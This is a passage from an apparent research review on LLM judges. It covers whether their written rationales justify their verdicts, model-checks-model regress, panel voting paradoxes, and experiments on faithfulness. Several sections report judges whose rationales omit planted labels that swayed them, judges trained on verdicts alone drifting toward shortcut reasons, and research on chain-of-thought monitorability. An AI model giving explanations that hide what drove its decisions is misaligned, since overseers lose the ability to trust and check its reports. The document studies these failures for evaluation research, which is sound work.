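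The claim about social support is false. Assistant 1 also advises spending time with friends and family, joining a support group and taking part in social activities. Alice had just listed this advice as common to both answers, calling it "connecting with others". Mindfulness is borderline, because only Assistant 2 uses the word, but its examples are meditation and deep breathing, which Assistant 1 recommends as relaxation techniques. Only the three named techniques are clearly new.

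Nobody corrects Alice in the published excerpt, which leaves out some of the text. Bob agrees with Alice's assessment but points out that Assistant 1 is more concise. Bob and Carol later conclude that whether brevity or detail is preferable depends on the reader, while Alice still leans towards Assistant 2. The final verdict is a tie, which matches the human label.

The next table sorts the main statements into those a reader can check, those too vague to check, and those that only weigh one quality against another.

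| Statement | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers recommend the seven shared strategies | Checkable | True |
| Assistant 2 adds social support | Checkable | False |
| Assistant 2 adds muscle relaxation, aromatherapy and massage | Checkable | True |
| Assistant 1 is more concise | Checkable | True if it means shorter |
| Both answers are comprehensive | Vague | Nobody says how much an answer must cover |
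| Both answers are equally consistent with the question | Vague | Nobody says what would make one less consistent |
| Detail helps someone who wants a variety of strategies | Weighting | Doesn't establish that this user wants variety |
| Brevity helps someone who is overwhelmed | Weighting | Doesn't establish that this user is overwhelmed |
| Both answers are equally valuable | Weighting | Restates the verdict |

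The closing verdict also describes both answers as "accurate", which a reader could check against medical sources. No agent discusses accuracy elsewhere in the excerpt.

Chan and colleagues praise Alice for holding to a position and Bob for introducing an alternative, and they describe the ending as a compromise based on mutual understanding. They don't check the agents' statements against the two answers, a comparison that would have exposed the mistake about social support.

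The mistake didn't cause a wrong verdict. It favoured Assistant 2, so correcting it would have strengthened the case for a tie. But the main argument for the tie is also weak. It says that some readers want detail and others want brevity, which is true of almost any two answers of different lengths, so it doesn't explain why these two deserved a tie when other such pairs have a winner.

### Why a free-form rationale doesn't certify a verdict

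The case against relying on free-form rationales has four premises:

1. A judge's average agreement with people doesn't establish that a particular verdict is right.
2. Unless there is some independent test of that verdict, someone has to check the reasons for it.
3. Free text usually lacks the fixed claims, stated weights and reference answer that such a check requires.
4. If another model does the checking, its reasons raise the same question.

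If all four hold, a free-form rationale can't give a reader enough reason to accept that its verdict is right.

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and 80% of items are easy. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, but it is wrong on 40% of hard items. The average may be enough for a developer comparing two chatbots over thousands of questions, but it is much less useful to a student who wants to appeal a grade.

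An answer key can settle some verdicts, such as those on multiple-choice questions, and a person can always judge an item afresh. But a person who does that no longer needs the rationale. Written reasons help someone check a verdict only if checking them takes less work than judging the item from scratch.

Free text makes that work harder in three ways. First, it has no fixed claims, so different readers will count different things. Alice's sentence about what Assistant 2 adds could contain three claims (mindfulness, social support and specific techniques) or five (if each technique counts separately). Even if two readers agree on what both answers say, a lenient reader who counts five claims and accepts mindfulness as new will find 80% of them true, while a strict reader who counts three and rejects mindfulness will find 33% true.

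True claims don't determine a verdict unless their weights are stated. Assistant 1 wins if brevity counts for more, and Assistant 2 wins if detail does. The agents give no weights, so their remarks about detail and brevity are as consistent with a win for either assistant as with a tie.

A reference answer would show which reasons the judge should have found. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests on mathematical proofs, provides such references by having experts mark the first fatal error in a proof and any repairable errors. A model then grades each checker's stated errors strictly against those marks, so a checker that blames a sound step gets no credit, even if its verdict is right. No comparable list exists for the answers about stress, and two careful people might write different lists.

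### Using one model to check another

Since people can't read millions of rationales, developers may want a second model to check the first. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, show both why this is attractive and where it leads. They trained a model, which they call a verifier, to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The main part of its training reward was

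R = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is an expert's. This formula ignores the stated flaws. If an expert gives a proof 0.5 for a missing step, a verifier that invents a different flaw and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check whether the stated flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis rated 0 for inventing flaws earns no reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. But those ratings are only as reliable as the meta-verifier, and a third model used to check it would need checking too.

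In practice, people have to end this regress. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on those ratings. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely, and the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

This works partly because checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one. If the objection is "Step 4 divides by x, but x may be zero", a checker can go straight to step 4. Each level of checking can therefore be easier than the one below it, so the regress doesn't make checking pointless.

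However, this advantage applies only to flaws that the first model reported. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned from similar checks. The prompt for those checks, given in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), excludes every part that the first evaluation accepted, so the checker isn't supposed to look for errors that the first model overlooked.

Running more checks helps if they miss different flaws. In their most intensive searches, Shao and colleagues ran 64 checks on each proof. If each check had only a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, and the checks were independent, the chance of all 64 missing it would be 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if every check misses the same 5% of flaws, those flaws will get through however many checks are run. Kohli found overlap among judges from different companies, which suggests that switching to another developer's model won't remove all such blind spots.

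Proofs are also a favourable case, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap. People often disagree about which open-ended answer is better, so even expert reviewers may not settle the regress of checking each judgment with another.

### Checking an argument without knowing its origin

The best objection to demanding faithfulness is that if a judge's argument is sound, the verdict is right even if something other than the argument caused it. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Computer science has a precise version of this objection.

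*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a "witness" with each answer. A simple checker can use the witness to confirm that the answer is correct for the given input, so the user doesn't have to trust the program.

One of their examples amounts to a seating problem. A host wants to divide guests between two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. If this is possible, the witness is a seating plan, which the host can check one quarrel at a time. If it is impossible, the witness is a ring of quarrels among an odd number of guests. Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Two of the three must share a table, so no plan can work. The host can see this without knowing how the program found the ring or whether it has bugs. McConnell and colleagues stress that the user must also be able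 to understand why the witness proves the answer.

Some of a judge's reasons can work like this:

- **Facts and arithmetic:** "Answer A states that 17 × 24 is 418." The product is 408, as anyone can confirm.
- **Counts:** "The reply has 312 words, and the user set a limit of 250." A program can count them.
- **Code:** "The function crashes when the list is empty." A developer can run it with an empty list.

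Each reason can be true even if the judge actually chose by position. But a flaw in A doesn't always make B better, because B may have a worse one. Checking the flaw settles the verdict only if the flaw is decisive, for example because the task has a strict word limit or only one answer can be correct.

The comparison with proofs fails when a judge has to weigh one quality against another. No group of guests can have both a workable seating plan and an odd ring of quarrels, so a valid witness for one answer rules out the other. But for the answers about stress, a judge could truthfully write that Assistant 1 gives nearly all the same advice in 135 words, or that Assistant 2 names three techniques that Assistant 1 leaves out. These reasons support opposite verdicts, and neither proves which answer is better.

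A rule such as "Prefer the shorter answer unless the longer one adds at least two strategies" could settle the matter. A reader could then check whether the judge had applied it correctly. Someone would still have to choose the rule, just as someone has to choose a checklist's weights.

Faithfulness also matters for predicting what a judge will do next. Suppose a judge picks the second answer because of its position, then correctly points out an arithmetic error in the first. The verdict is right, but a developer who believes the stated reason will expect the judge to catch the error when the answers swap places, and it may not. A user who only wants to contest one verdict can ignore this problem if the argument is sound, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to use the judge on new kinds of tasks.

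### When a panel has no shared reasons

Voting creates another difficulty, even if every judge gives true and faithful reasons. Suppose a text passes only if it is both accurate and complete, and three judges assess it as follows.

| | Accurate? | Complete? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Fail |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Fail |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Fail** |

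The majority's verdicts contradict each other even though each judge is consistent. A text passes if it is accurate and complete, and majorities find this text to be both, yet a majority also fails it. Judge 2 fails it for missing content and Judge 3 for inaccuracy, but in each case the other two judges reject the reason.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In a contract case, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can accept each condition while a different majority finds the defendant not liable.

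The conflict can arise even when the verdict is unanimous. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will vote for the plan only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the plan, even though two of the three accept each condition.

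How often this would happen on a panel of LLM judges is uncertain. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose three judges assess accuracy and completeness independently, with a 70% chance of saying yes to each. One judge says yes to both with probability 0.49, only to accuracy with probability 0.21 and only to completeness with probability 0.21. The conflict requires one judge of each kind, in any of six orders, so its probability is

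6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.13

In a very large panel of this kind, the conflict would be almost certain, because about 70% of judges would accept each criterion but only 49% would accept both. If each criterion had an 80% chance of a yes, about 64% would accept both, and the conflict would become rare as the panel grew. The conflict is also less likely if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, because it depends on them objecting to different things.

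List and Pettit proved that a cleverer vote can't always avoid the problem. They set three conditions for a voting rule. It must accept any combination of consistent opinions, treat all judges equally, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. No rule that meets all three can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments. Every way out therefore has a cost:

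- **Vote only on the criteria.** A program can derive the verdict from the majority's answers. The text in the table would then pass, although two of the three judges would fail it.
- **Let one judge decide.** A meta-judge that selects a single judgment keeps its reasons and verdict together, but the other judges' objections no longer count.
- **Require a larger majority.** With three connected propositions, consistency requires more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three judges or seven out of nine. In the table, no criterion or verdict has enough votes, so the panel decides nothing.
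- **Bring the judges closer together.** Discussion may do this, but it can also make their votes less independent.

Majority voting stays consistent even when judges disagree, as long as they can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. Judges who differ only in strictness meet this condition. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), where three models vote on individual assertions about each answer, found that strictness explained much of their disagreement, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the strictest. Such a panel should face the dilemma less often than one whose members apply different criteria.

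Using scores doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the analysis to averages and medians, and mention combining inputs from several AI agents as one application. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures, but this doesn't hold for the medians or the averages of their estimates. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion.

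For LLM judges, the result depends on how they combine criteria. If every judge adds up scores with the same weights, the average of the judges' totals equals the total of their average scores on each criterion. Medians don't have this property. Suppose three judges score accuracy and clarity at 5 and 1, 1 and 5, and 4 and 4. The median score is 4 on both criteria, for a total of 8, but the judges' own totals are 6, 6 and 8, with a median of 6.

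One extreme score can shift an average a long way, and the average can be a score that no judge gave. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses medians for its three-judge panels partly for this reason. If two judges find that a memo satisfies a requirement and one doesn't, the average is 0.67, although every judge gave either 1 or 0.

A meta-judge that writes one rationale for a panel may hide such conflicts. To explain why the text in the table failed, it would have to cite inaccuracy or incompleteness, and two of the three judges had found no such fault.

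## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Reading a rationale can't show whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, so researchers need experiments. They can change whether a judge writes its verdict or its reasons first, or add something irrelevant to the prompt and see how the verdict and reasons change.

### Scores before reasons

An early judge model shows why the order of score and reasons matters. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) fine-tuned open models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4. Each model judges alone, without splitting the judgment into parts. It reads a question and two answers, scores each answer, and then writes its reasons if the user wants them.

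In one example, the question states that a band released two albums and asks how many it would have produced with two more. Answer 1 is "4", and answer 2 breaks off mid-sentence. JudgeLM gives scores of 10 and 1, then explains that answer 1 is accurate and answer 2 is incomplete. The explanation is true and supports the verdict. But a language model generates each word using only the text before it, so an explanation written after the scores could not have influenced them. It may still describe why the model gave those scores.

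Zhu and colleagues chose this order mainly for speed. On eight GPUs, the smallest JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs of answers in 3 minutes without reasons and in 50 minutes with them. They also trained a version that writes its reasons first. The table compares the two versions, with position bias measured by judging each pair with its answers in both orders.

| | Scores first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
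| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.87% | 75.54% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 73.45% | 74.39% |
| Inconsistent, favouring the first position | 19.83% | 15.05% |
| Inconsistent, favouring the second position | 6.72% | 10.56% |
| Imbalance between the two positions (points) | 13.11 | 4.50 |

Writing the reasons first left agreement essentially unchanged and cut the imbalance in favour of the first position by about two thirds. However, the total share of inconsistent verdicts barely fell, from 26.55% to 25.61%. Training on each pair in both orders improved consistency more, raising the share of consistent verdicts to 78.89%. All these versions had 7 billion parameters and were trained on only 3,500 judgments, so a stronger judge might benefit differently.

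JudgeLM's headline agreement of over 90% is with GPT-4, the model it was trained to imitate, not with people. On another test set with human labels, the three sizes of JudgeLM agreed with people on 65%, 69% and 75% of items. The largest did better than GPT-4, which agreed with people on 66%.

### Planting a cue

Even when the model writes its reasons before its verdict, something else may have determined the verdict. Researchers usually test for this by planting a cue, such as a hint or a label, that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answer changes, the cue influenced it, and they check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

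The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they found that models can use step-by-step reasoning to justify answers taken from superficial cues in the prompt. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports that those models often followed a hint containing the answer but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints, though less of it in reasoning models.

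Marioriyad and colleagues then applied the cue test to judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations posted on Reddit, and added invented labels dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, but in only 42% when the researchers swapped the labels. None of its rationales mentioned the dates; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

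The 30-point shift is a net figure, because a verdict that changes from the first answer to the second cancels out one that changes in the other direction. At least 30% of the verdicts must have changed, and possibly more.

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used six judges and labels for other attributes, such as the author's education. It also included 100 pairs of creative texts from the LitBench collection, and the table gives the results for those pairs. "Shift" is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped, and "mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the label.

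| Judge | New or old: shift | New or old: mentioned | Educated or not: shift | Educated or not: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

All six judges favoured texts labelled "new" or "educated", but few of their rationales mentioned either label. On ELI5's factual questions, Qwen and Gemma mentioned the date labels more often, in 57% and 46% of their rationales, but the labels still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points.

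On ELI5, by contrast, Qwen mentioned labels describing the author as Black or White in 46% of its rationales, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. A rationale can therefore mention a cue that had almost no net effect or leave out one that had a large effect.

Some of the labels are partly relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and GPT-4o had an 18-point preference for ELI5 answers labelled as an expert's over answers from an unknown source, as a cautious reader might. This justification is weaker for fiction, where the average shift was larger (23 points, compared with 18 for ELI5), and it doesn't explain why the rationales didn't mention the labels. With 100 pairs in each test, shifts of a few points could be noise, but shifts of 30 or 70 points are too large for that.

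The results are less surprising given the prompt, which has the judge give the number of the better response and then "a brief explanation", the same order that JudgeLM uses. A brief explanation also has little room to cover every influence. The test therefore shows that explanations written after a verdict can leave out an important influence on it, but not what would happen if the judge had to reason first.

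### Can a rationale be faithful without naming the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's answer depends on many calculations at once, and any explanation in ordinary language has to leave most of them out. The hint's influence may be one of the things left out.

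They first reproduced the standard result. Three small models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to an answer they had not chosen before. The hint either said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, gave the answer in a line of metadata, or marked it with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

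Zaman and Srivastava then put that reasoning through other tests. One replaces all of it with three dots, and the reasoning passes if the answer changes, since that shows it mattered. Reasoning that had failed the cue test passed this one in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. Another test alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning. With Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable cases passed, although this test is easy to pass because a single influential step is enough.

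They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, it was close to 90%. This suggests that the model can report the hint and often doesn't, but it offers little comfort to someone reading a single rationale. If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

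1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A reader who sees only one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50% with the professor hint. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models with the metadata or black-square hints.

Their most direct evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Write p(input, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

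direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises the 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. That reasoning would then have affected the answer, even if it never mentioned the hint.

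With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Results were mixed for two larger models. For Qwen3-32B with metadata, the reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

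The weakest part of the study is how it used a language model to detect mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions the model flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. That check didn't cover the repeated samples, where false detections could inflate the chance of finding at least one mention.

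This defence is of limited help to LLM judges, because a label can affect the verdict indirectly, through the written reasoning, only if the reasoning comes before the verdict. In JudgeLM's standard format and in the label tests on judges, the verdict came first, so the reasoning could not have passed on the label's influence.

Second, reasoning that shapes a verdict can still mislead its reader. A judge that sees an answer labeled 2025 might write at length about how current the examples are, then prefer the answer because of what it wrote. The stated reasons contributed to the verdict, but a reader couldn't learn from them that the judge might have praised the other answer if the labels had been reversed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that draws a similar distinction, in which models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because their reasoning omits key factors.

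Future judges may also depend less on what they write. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models that start out better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down.

### The same summaries with different labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines whether a judge's verdict and explanation stay the same when irrelevant cues change. This stability is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation.

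For most of the experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of a document with the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs and found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them, so a good judge should usually declare a tie. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs each under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 is labelled as the work of a language model, and summary 2 as the work of an older program that copies sentences from the document.
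- **Flip:** the two labels swap places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry official-looking badges that contain no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with the flipped labels, then sees the "true" ones and judges again.

The condition names come from tests in which an older program wrote one of the two summaries. In the paraphrased pairs, a language model wrote both, so even the "true" labels are wrong for one summary in each pair.

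Each judge compared two summaries in three ways. With the direct prompt, it gave a verdict and a short explanation. A second prompt listed four criteria to consider: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third method, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge had to write notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, before giving a verdict. It then had to score both summaries using only those notes, which it could not change, and the scores determined the verdict.

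With this method, the judge in the earlier example about the seasons would quote "In summer the Earth moves closer to the Sun" as an error before scoring answer A for accuracy. If it then gave A full marks, a reader could see that the score conflicted with the note.

The table shows the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs. Each cell gives wins for summary 1, ties, and wins for summary 2.

| Labels | Direct prompt | Named criteria | Locked evidence |
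|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 470 / 0 / 530 | 110 / 804 / 86 | 37 / 924 / 39 |
| Truth | 860 / 0 / 140 | 660 / 198 / 142 | 42 / 920 / 38 |
| Flip | 760 / 0 / 240 | 645 / 200 / 155 | 41 / 917 / 42 |
| Placebo | 680 / 0 / 320 | 620 / 213 / 167 | 44 / 917 / 39 |

With the direct prompt, the judge never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. When the prompt named the criteria, the judge declared ties on 80% of unlabelled pairs, but on only about 20% when labels were added. With locked evidence, the labels made almost no difference. The other four judges showed the same pattern. Across all five, the share of ties under named criteria fell from 71–84% without labels to 7–24% with them, while under locked evidence it stayed between 82% and 94%.

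It is less clear that the judges followed the content of the labels. If Llama had favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label, summary 1 should have won less often when that label moved to summary 2. Instead, it won 760 times, far more than without labels. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under each of the truth, flip and placebo conditions. The results would make more sense if the flip counts recorded wins for the label instead of the summary, but Tapwal and colleagues state that the numbering of the summaries stayed fixed. They also describe the flip results inconsistently, in one place as strong attraction to the labelled side and in another as movement away from it.

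### What locking the evidence changed

The largest difference came when the judges saw the corrected labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the direct prompt, 76% to 82% with named criteria, and 5% to 22% with locked evidence.

The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but it could have more than one cause. Some revisions may be a response to the correction itself, since a model may take it as a sign that its first verdict was wrong. The experiment can't rule this out because it has no condition in which the judge gives a second verdict without new labels. Mistral chose summary 1 in every pair under both the truth and flip conditions, yet it revised 76% of its verdicts when the labels changed from one to the other, which suggests that some of its revisions were responses to the correction itself.

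Locked-evidence judges also began with a tie on most pairs. A tie is the right verdict for summaries with the same content, but a judge that answered "tie" to everything would also never revise a verdict and would resist every cue. To show that locking improves judgment, researchers would also need to test pairs in which one summary is better and check that the locked judge picks it. Tapwal and colleagues found that judges nearly always preferred language-model summaries to those of older programs, but they don't specify which prompt produced those results.

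The experiment also does not establish which part of the method helped. Proof-Before-Preference moves the reasons ahead of the verdict, requires quotations, adds separate scores and forbids later changes. A condition that put the reasons first but allowed later changes would have shown how much of the improvement comes from order alone. In JudgeLM, order alone made position bias more balanced but did not make the verdicts much more stable, so the quotations or the ban on later changes may matter more.

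The named-criteria prompt is a weak comparison. Tapwal and colleagues describe a judge that scores each criterion before deciding, but their printed prompt only lists the criteria, then asks for a verdict followed by an explanation. Apart from that list, it is nearly identical to the direct prompt. Its results therefore don't apply to methods that score each criterion separately, such as Branch-Solve-Merge.

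The lock is also only an instruction. In the printed prompt, the labels and summaries remain visible while the judge takes notes and assigns scores, so a label could influence which passages the judge quotes, and the judge could use material outside its notes when scoring. Removing the labels would prevent the first problem, and showing only the notes at the scoring stage would prevent the second.

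### Wordiness and confidence

Cues in the text itself are harder to remove from a prompt than labels, so Tapwal and colleagues tested two of them. They padded one summary with redundant sentences and, in a separate test, rewrote one in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. The table gives the range over the five judges. "Shift" is the percentage-point increase in verdicts favoring the altered summary. "Matching explanations" is the share of explanations whose wording fits the cue, for example by describing padding as detail.

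| | Direct prompt | Named criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness: shift | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Wordiness: matching explanations | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Confidence: shift | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Confidence: matching explanations | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Judging by named criteria without the lock did worst on both tests. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency. A list of criteria may give a judge more places to reward style, and a legitimate criterion to cite each time. The shifts are modest, though, and much smaller than those the labels caused.

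An explanation that matches the cue can still be faithful. If a confident tone swayed the judge and the judge praises that tone in its explanation, the explanation reports a real influence on the verdict, even though tone is a poor reason. Marioriyad and colleagues would count such a mention in the judge's favour, because they measure whether the judge discloses a cue. Tapwal and colleagues count it as a sign of rationalisation, because they measure whether the cue changes what the judge writes.

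Tapwal and colleagues also measured how far an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated

drift = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. For the label tests, they report a drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By their own formula, that requires a cosine between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should share most of their subject matter, so values that close to opposites are implausible. If the researchers had left out the division by two, the cosines would be a more believable 0.19 to 0.25. The figures for wordiness and confidence, between 0.08 and 0.28, don't have this problem. They correspond to cosines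 between 0.84 and 0.44, with the least drift under locked evidence.

All five judges are small models by 2026 standards, and each ran once at a setting that removes randomness. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs the margin of error on a single percentage is about three points. The larger uncertainty is whether the results would hold with other prompts and tasks or with stronger judges.

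Their tests also don't show whether the locked notes determine the scores. Researchers could check by intervening on the notes, much as Zaman and Srivastava did with written reasoning. They could swap the notes on the two summaries before the scoring step. A judge that relied on its notes would then swap the scores too, so unchanged scores would mean that something other than the quoted evidence produced them.

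## Right verdicts given for wrong reasons

Cue tests can reveal that something unstated influenced a verdict, but they don't show whether the stated reasons were good. Researchers can assess those reasons by comparing them with the ones experts gave for the same pair of answers. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for 19 models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), then trained judges to give reasons closer to the experts'.

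### Counting the expert reasons a judge finds

The Qwen team started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers and explained their preferences. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks. Their procedure, MetaJudge, has three steps.

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on each pair into separate, specific reasons. It drops vague remarks, duplicates and points on which the experts contradicted each other. The test includes only pairs with three to seven remaining reasons, and the average is 4.4.
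2. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict.
3. Another model, Qwen3-235B, compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one expert reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times.

Rationale consistency is the average share of expert reasons that the judge recovers:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

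Here N is the number of pairs, Hₖ is the number of expert reasons for pair k, and Sₖ is the highest total match score the two lists allow. If there are four expert reasons and the judge's matches score 1, 0.75 and 0.25, the pair scores 2/4, or 0.5. Extra reasons don't lower the score, even if they are false. A pair with seven expert reasons can't score above 5/7, because the judge may give only five.

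### The advertising example

One user in the dataset asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags, and Answer B offers three labelled options that name the product. The experts preferred B, and so did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The table shows which of the experts' four reasons each model found.

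| Expert reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| **Score** | **0 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which promised ads of under 100 characters. It took that heading as evidence that B respected the limit and didn't check how long A's slogans were.

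The experts' reasons are also open to question. In the published text, three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters, but only if their hashtags are counted, and the user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words. The last reason is a fault in the winning answer, so a judge gets credit for noticing something that counts against its own verdict. Of the four questions about a rationale, the score therefore addresses only whether a competent person would give the judge's reasons.

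The best of the 19 models scored about 0.4. Some models with similar accuracy had very different scores. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. The Qwen team calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to protect different goals of its own, but these experiments don't test for any intent to deceive. The score is an average that also includes pairs on which the judge's verdict was wrong, so a low score doesn't by itself show how often a judge is right for the wrong reasons.

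### How training on verdicts alone changes the reasons

A generative reward model is a judge that writes reasons before its verdict and whose verdicts then serve to train another model. Developers usually reward such a judge only for reaching the same verdict as people. The Qwen team compared this with a joint reward:

joint reward = verdict reward × reason reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reason reward also depends on the order of the judge's reasons. For each reason that matches one of the experts', a program calculates the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert reasons. If the experts gave four reasons and only the judge's first two match, the reason reward is (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5. If the matches come fourth and fifth instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. A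 right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing.

The table compares the original model with the two trained versions. "One-sided praise" is the share of reasons that DeepSeek-R1 labelled as praising one answer without comparing it with the other.

| | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
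| One-sided praise | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

The verdict reward rose almost identically under both methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the reasons got worse. After verdict-only training, the judge relied more on remarks such as "the code has a logical error", without locating the error. The Qwen team attributes this to careful checking adding little to the verdict reward, so that training favoured easier cues that led to the same verdicts.

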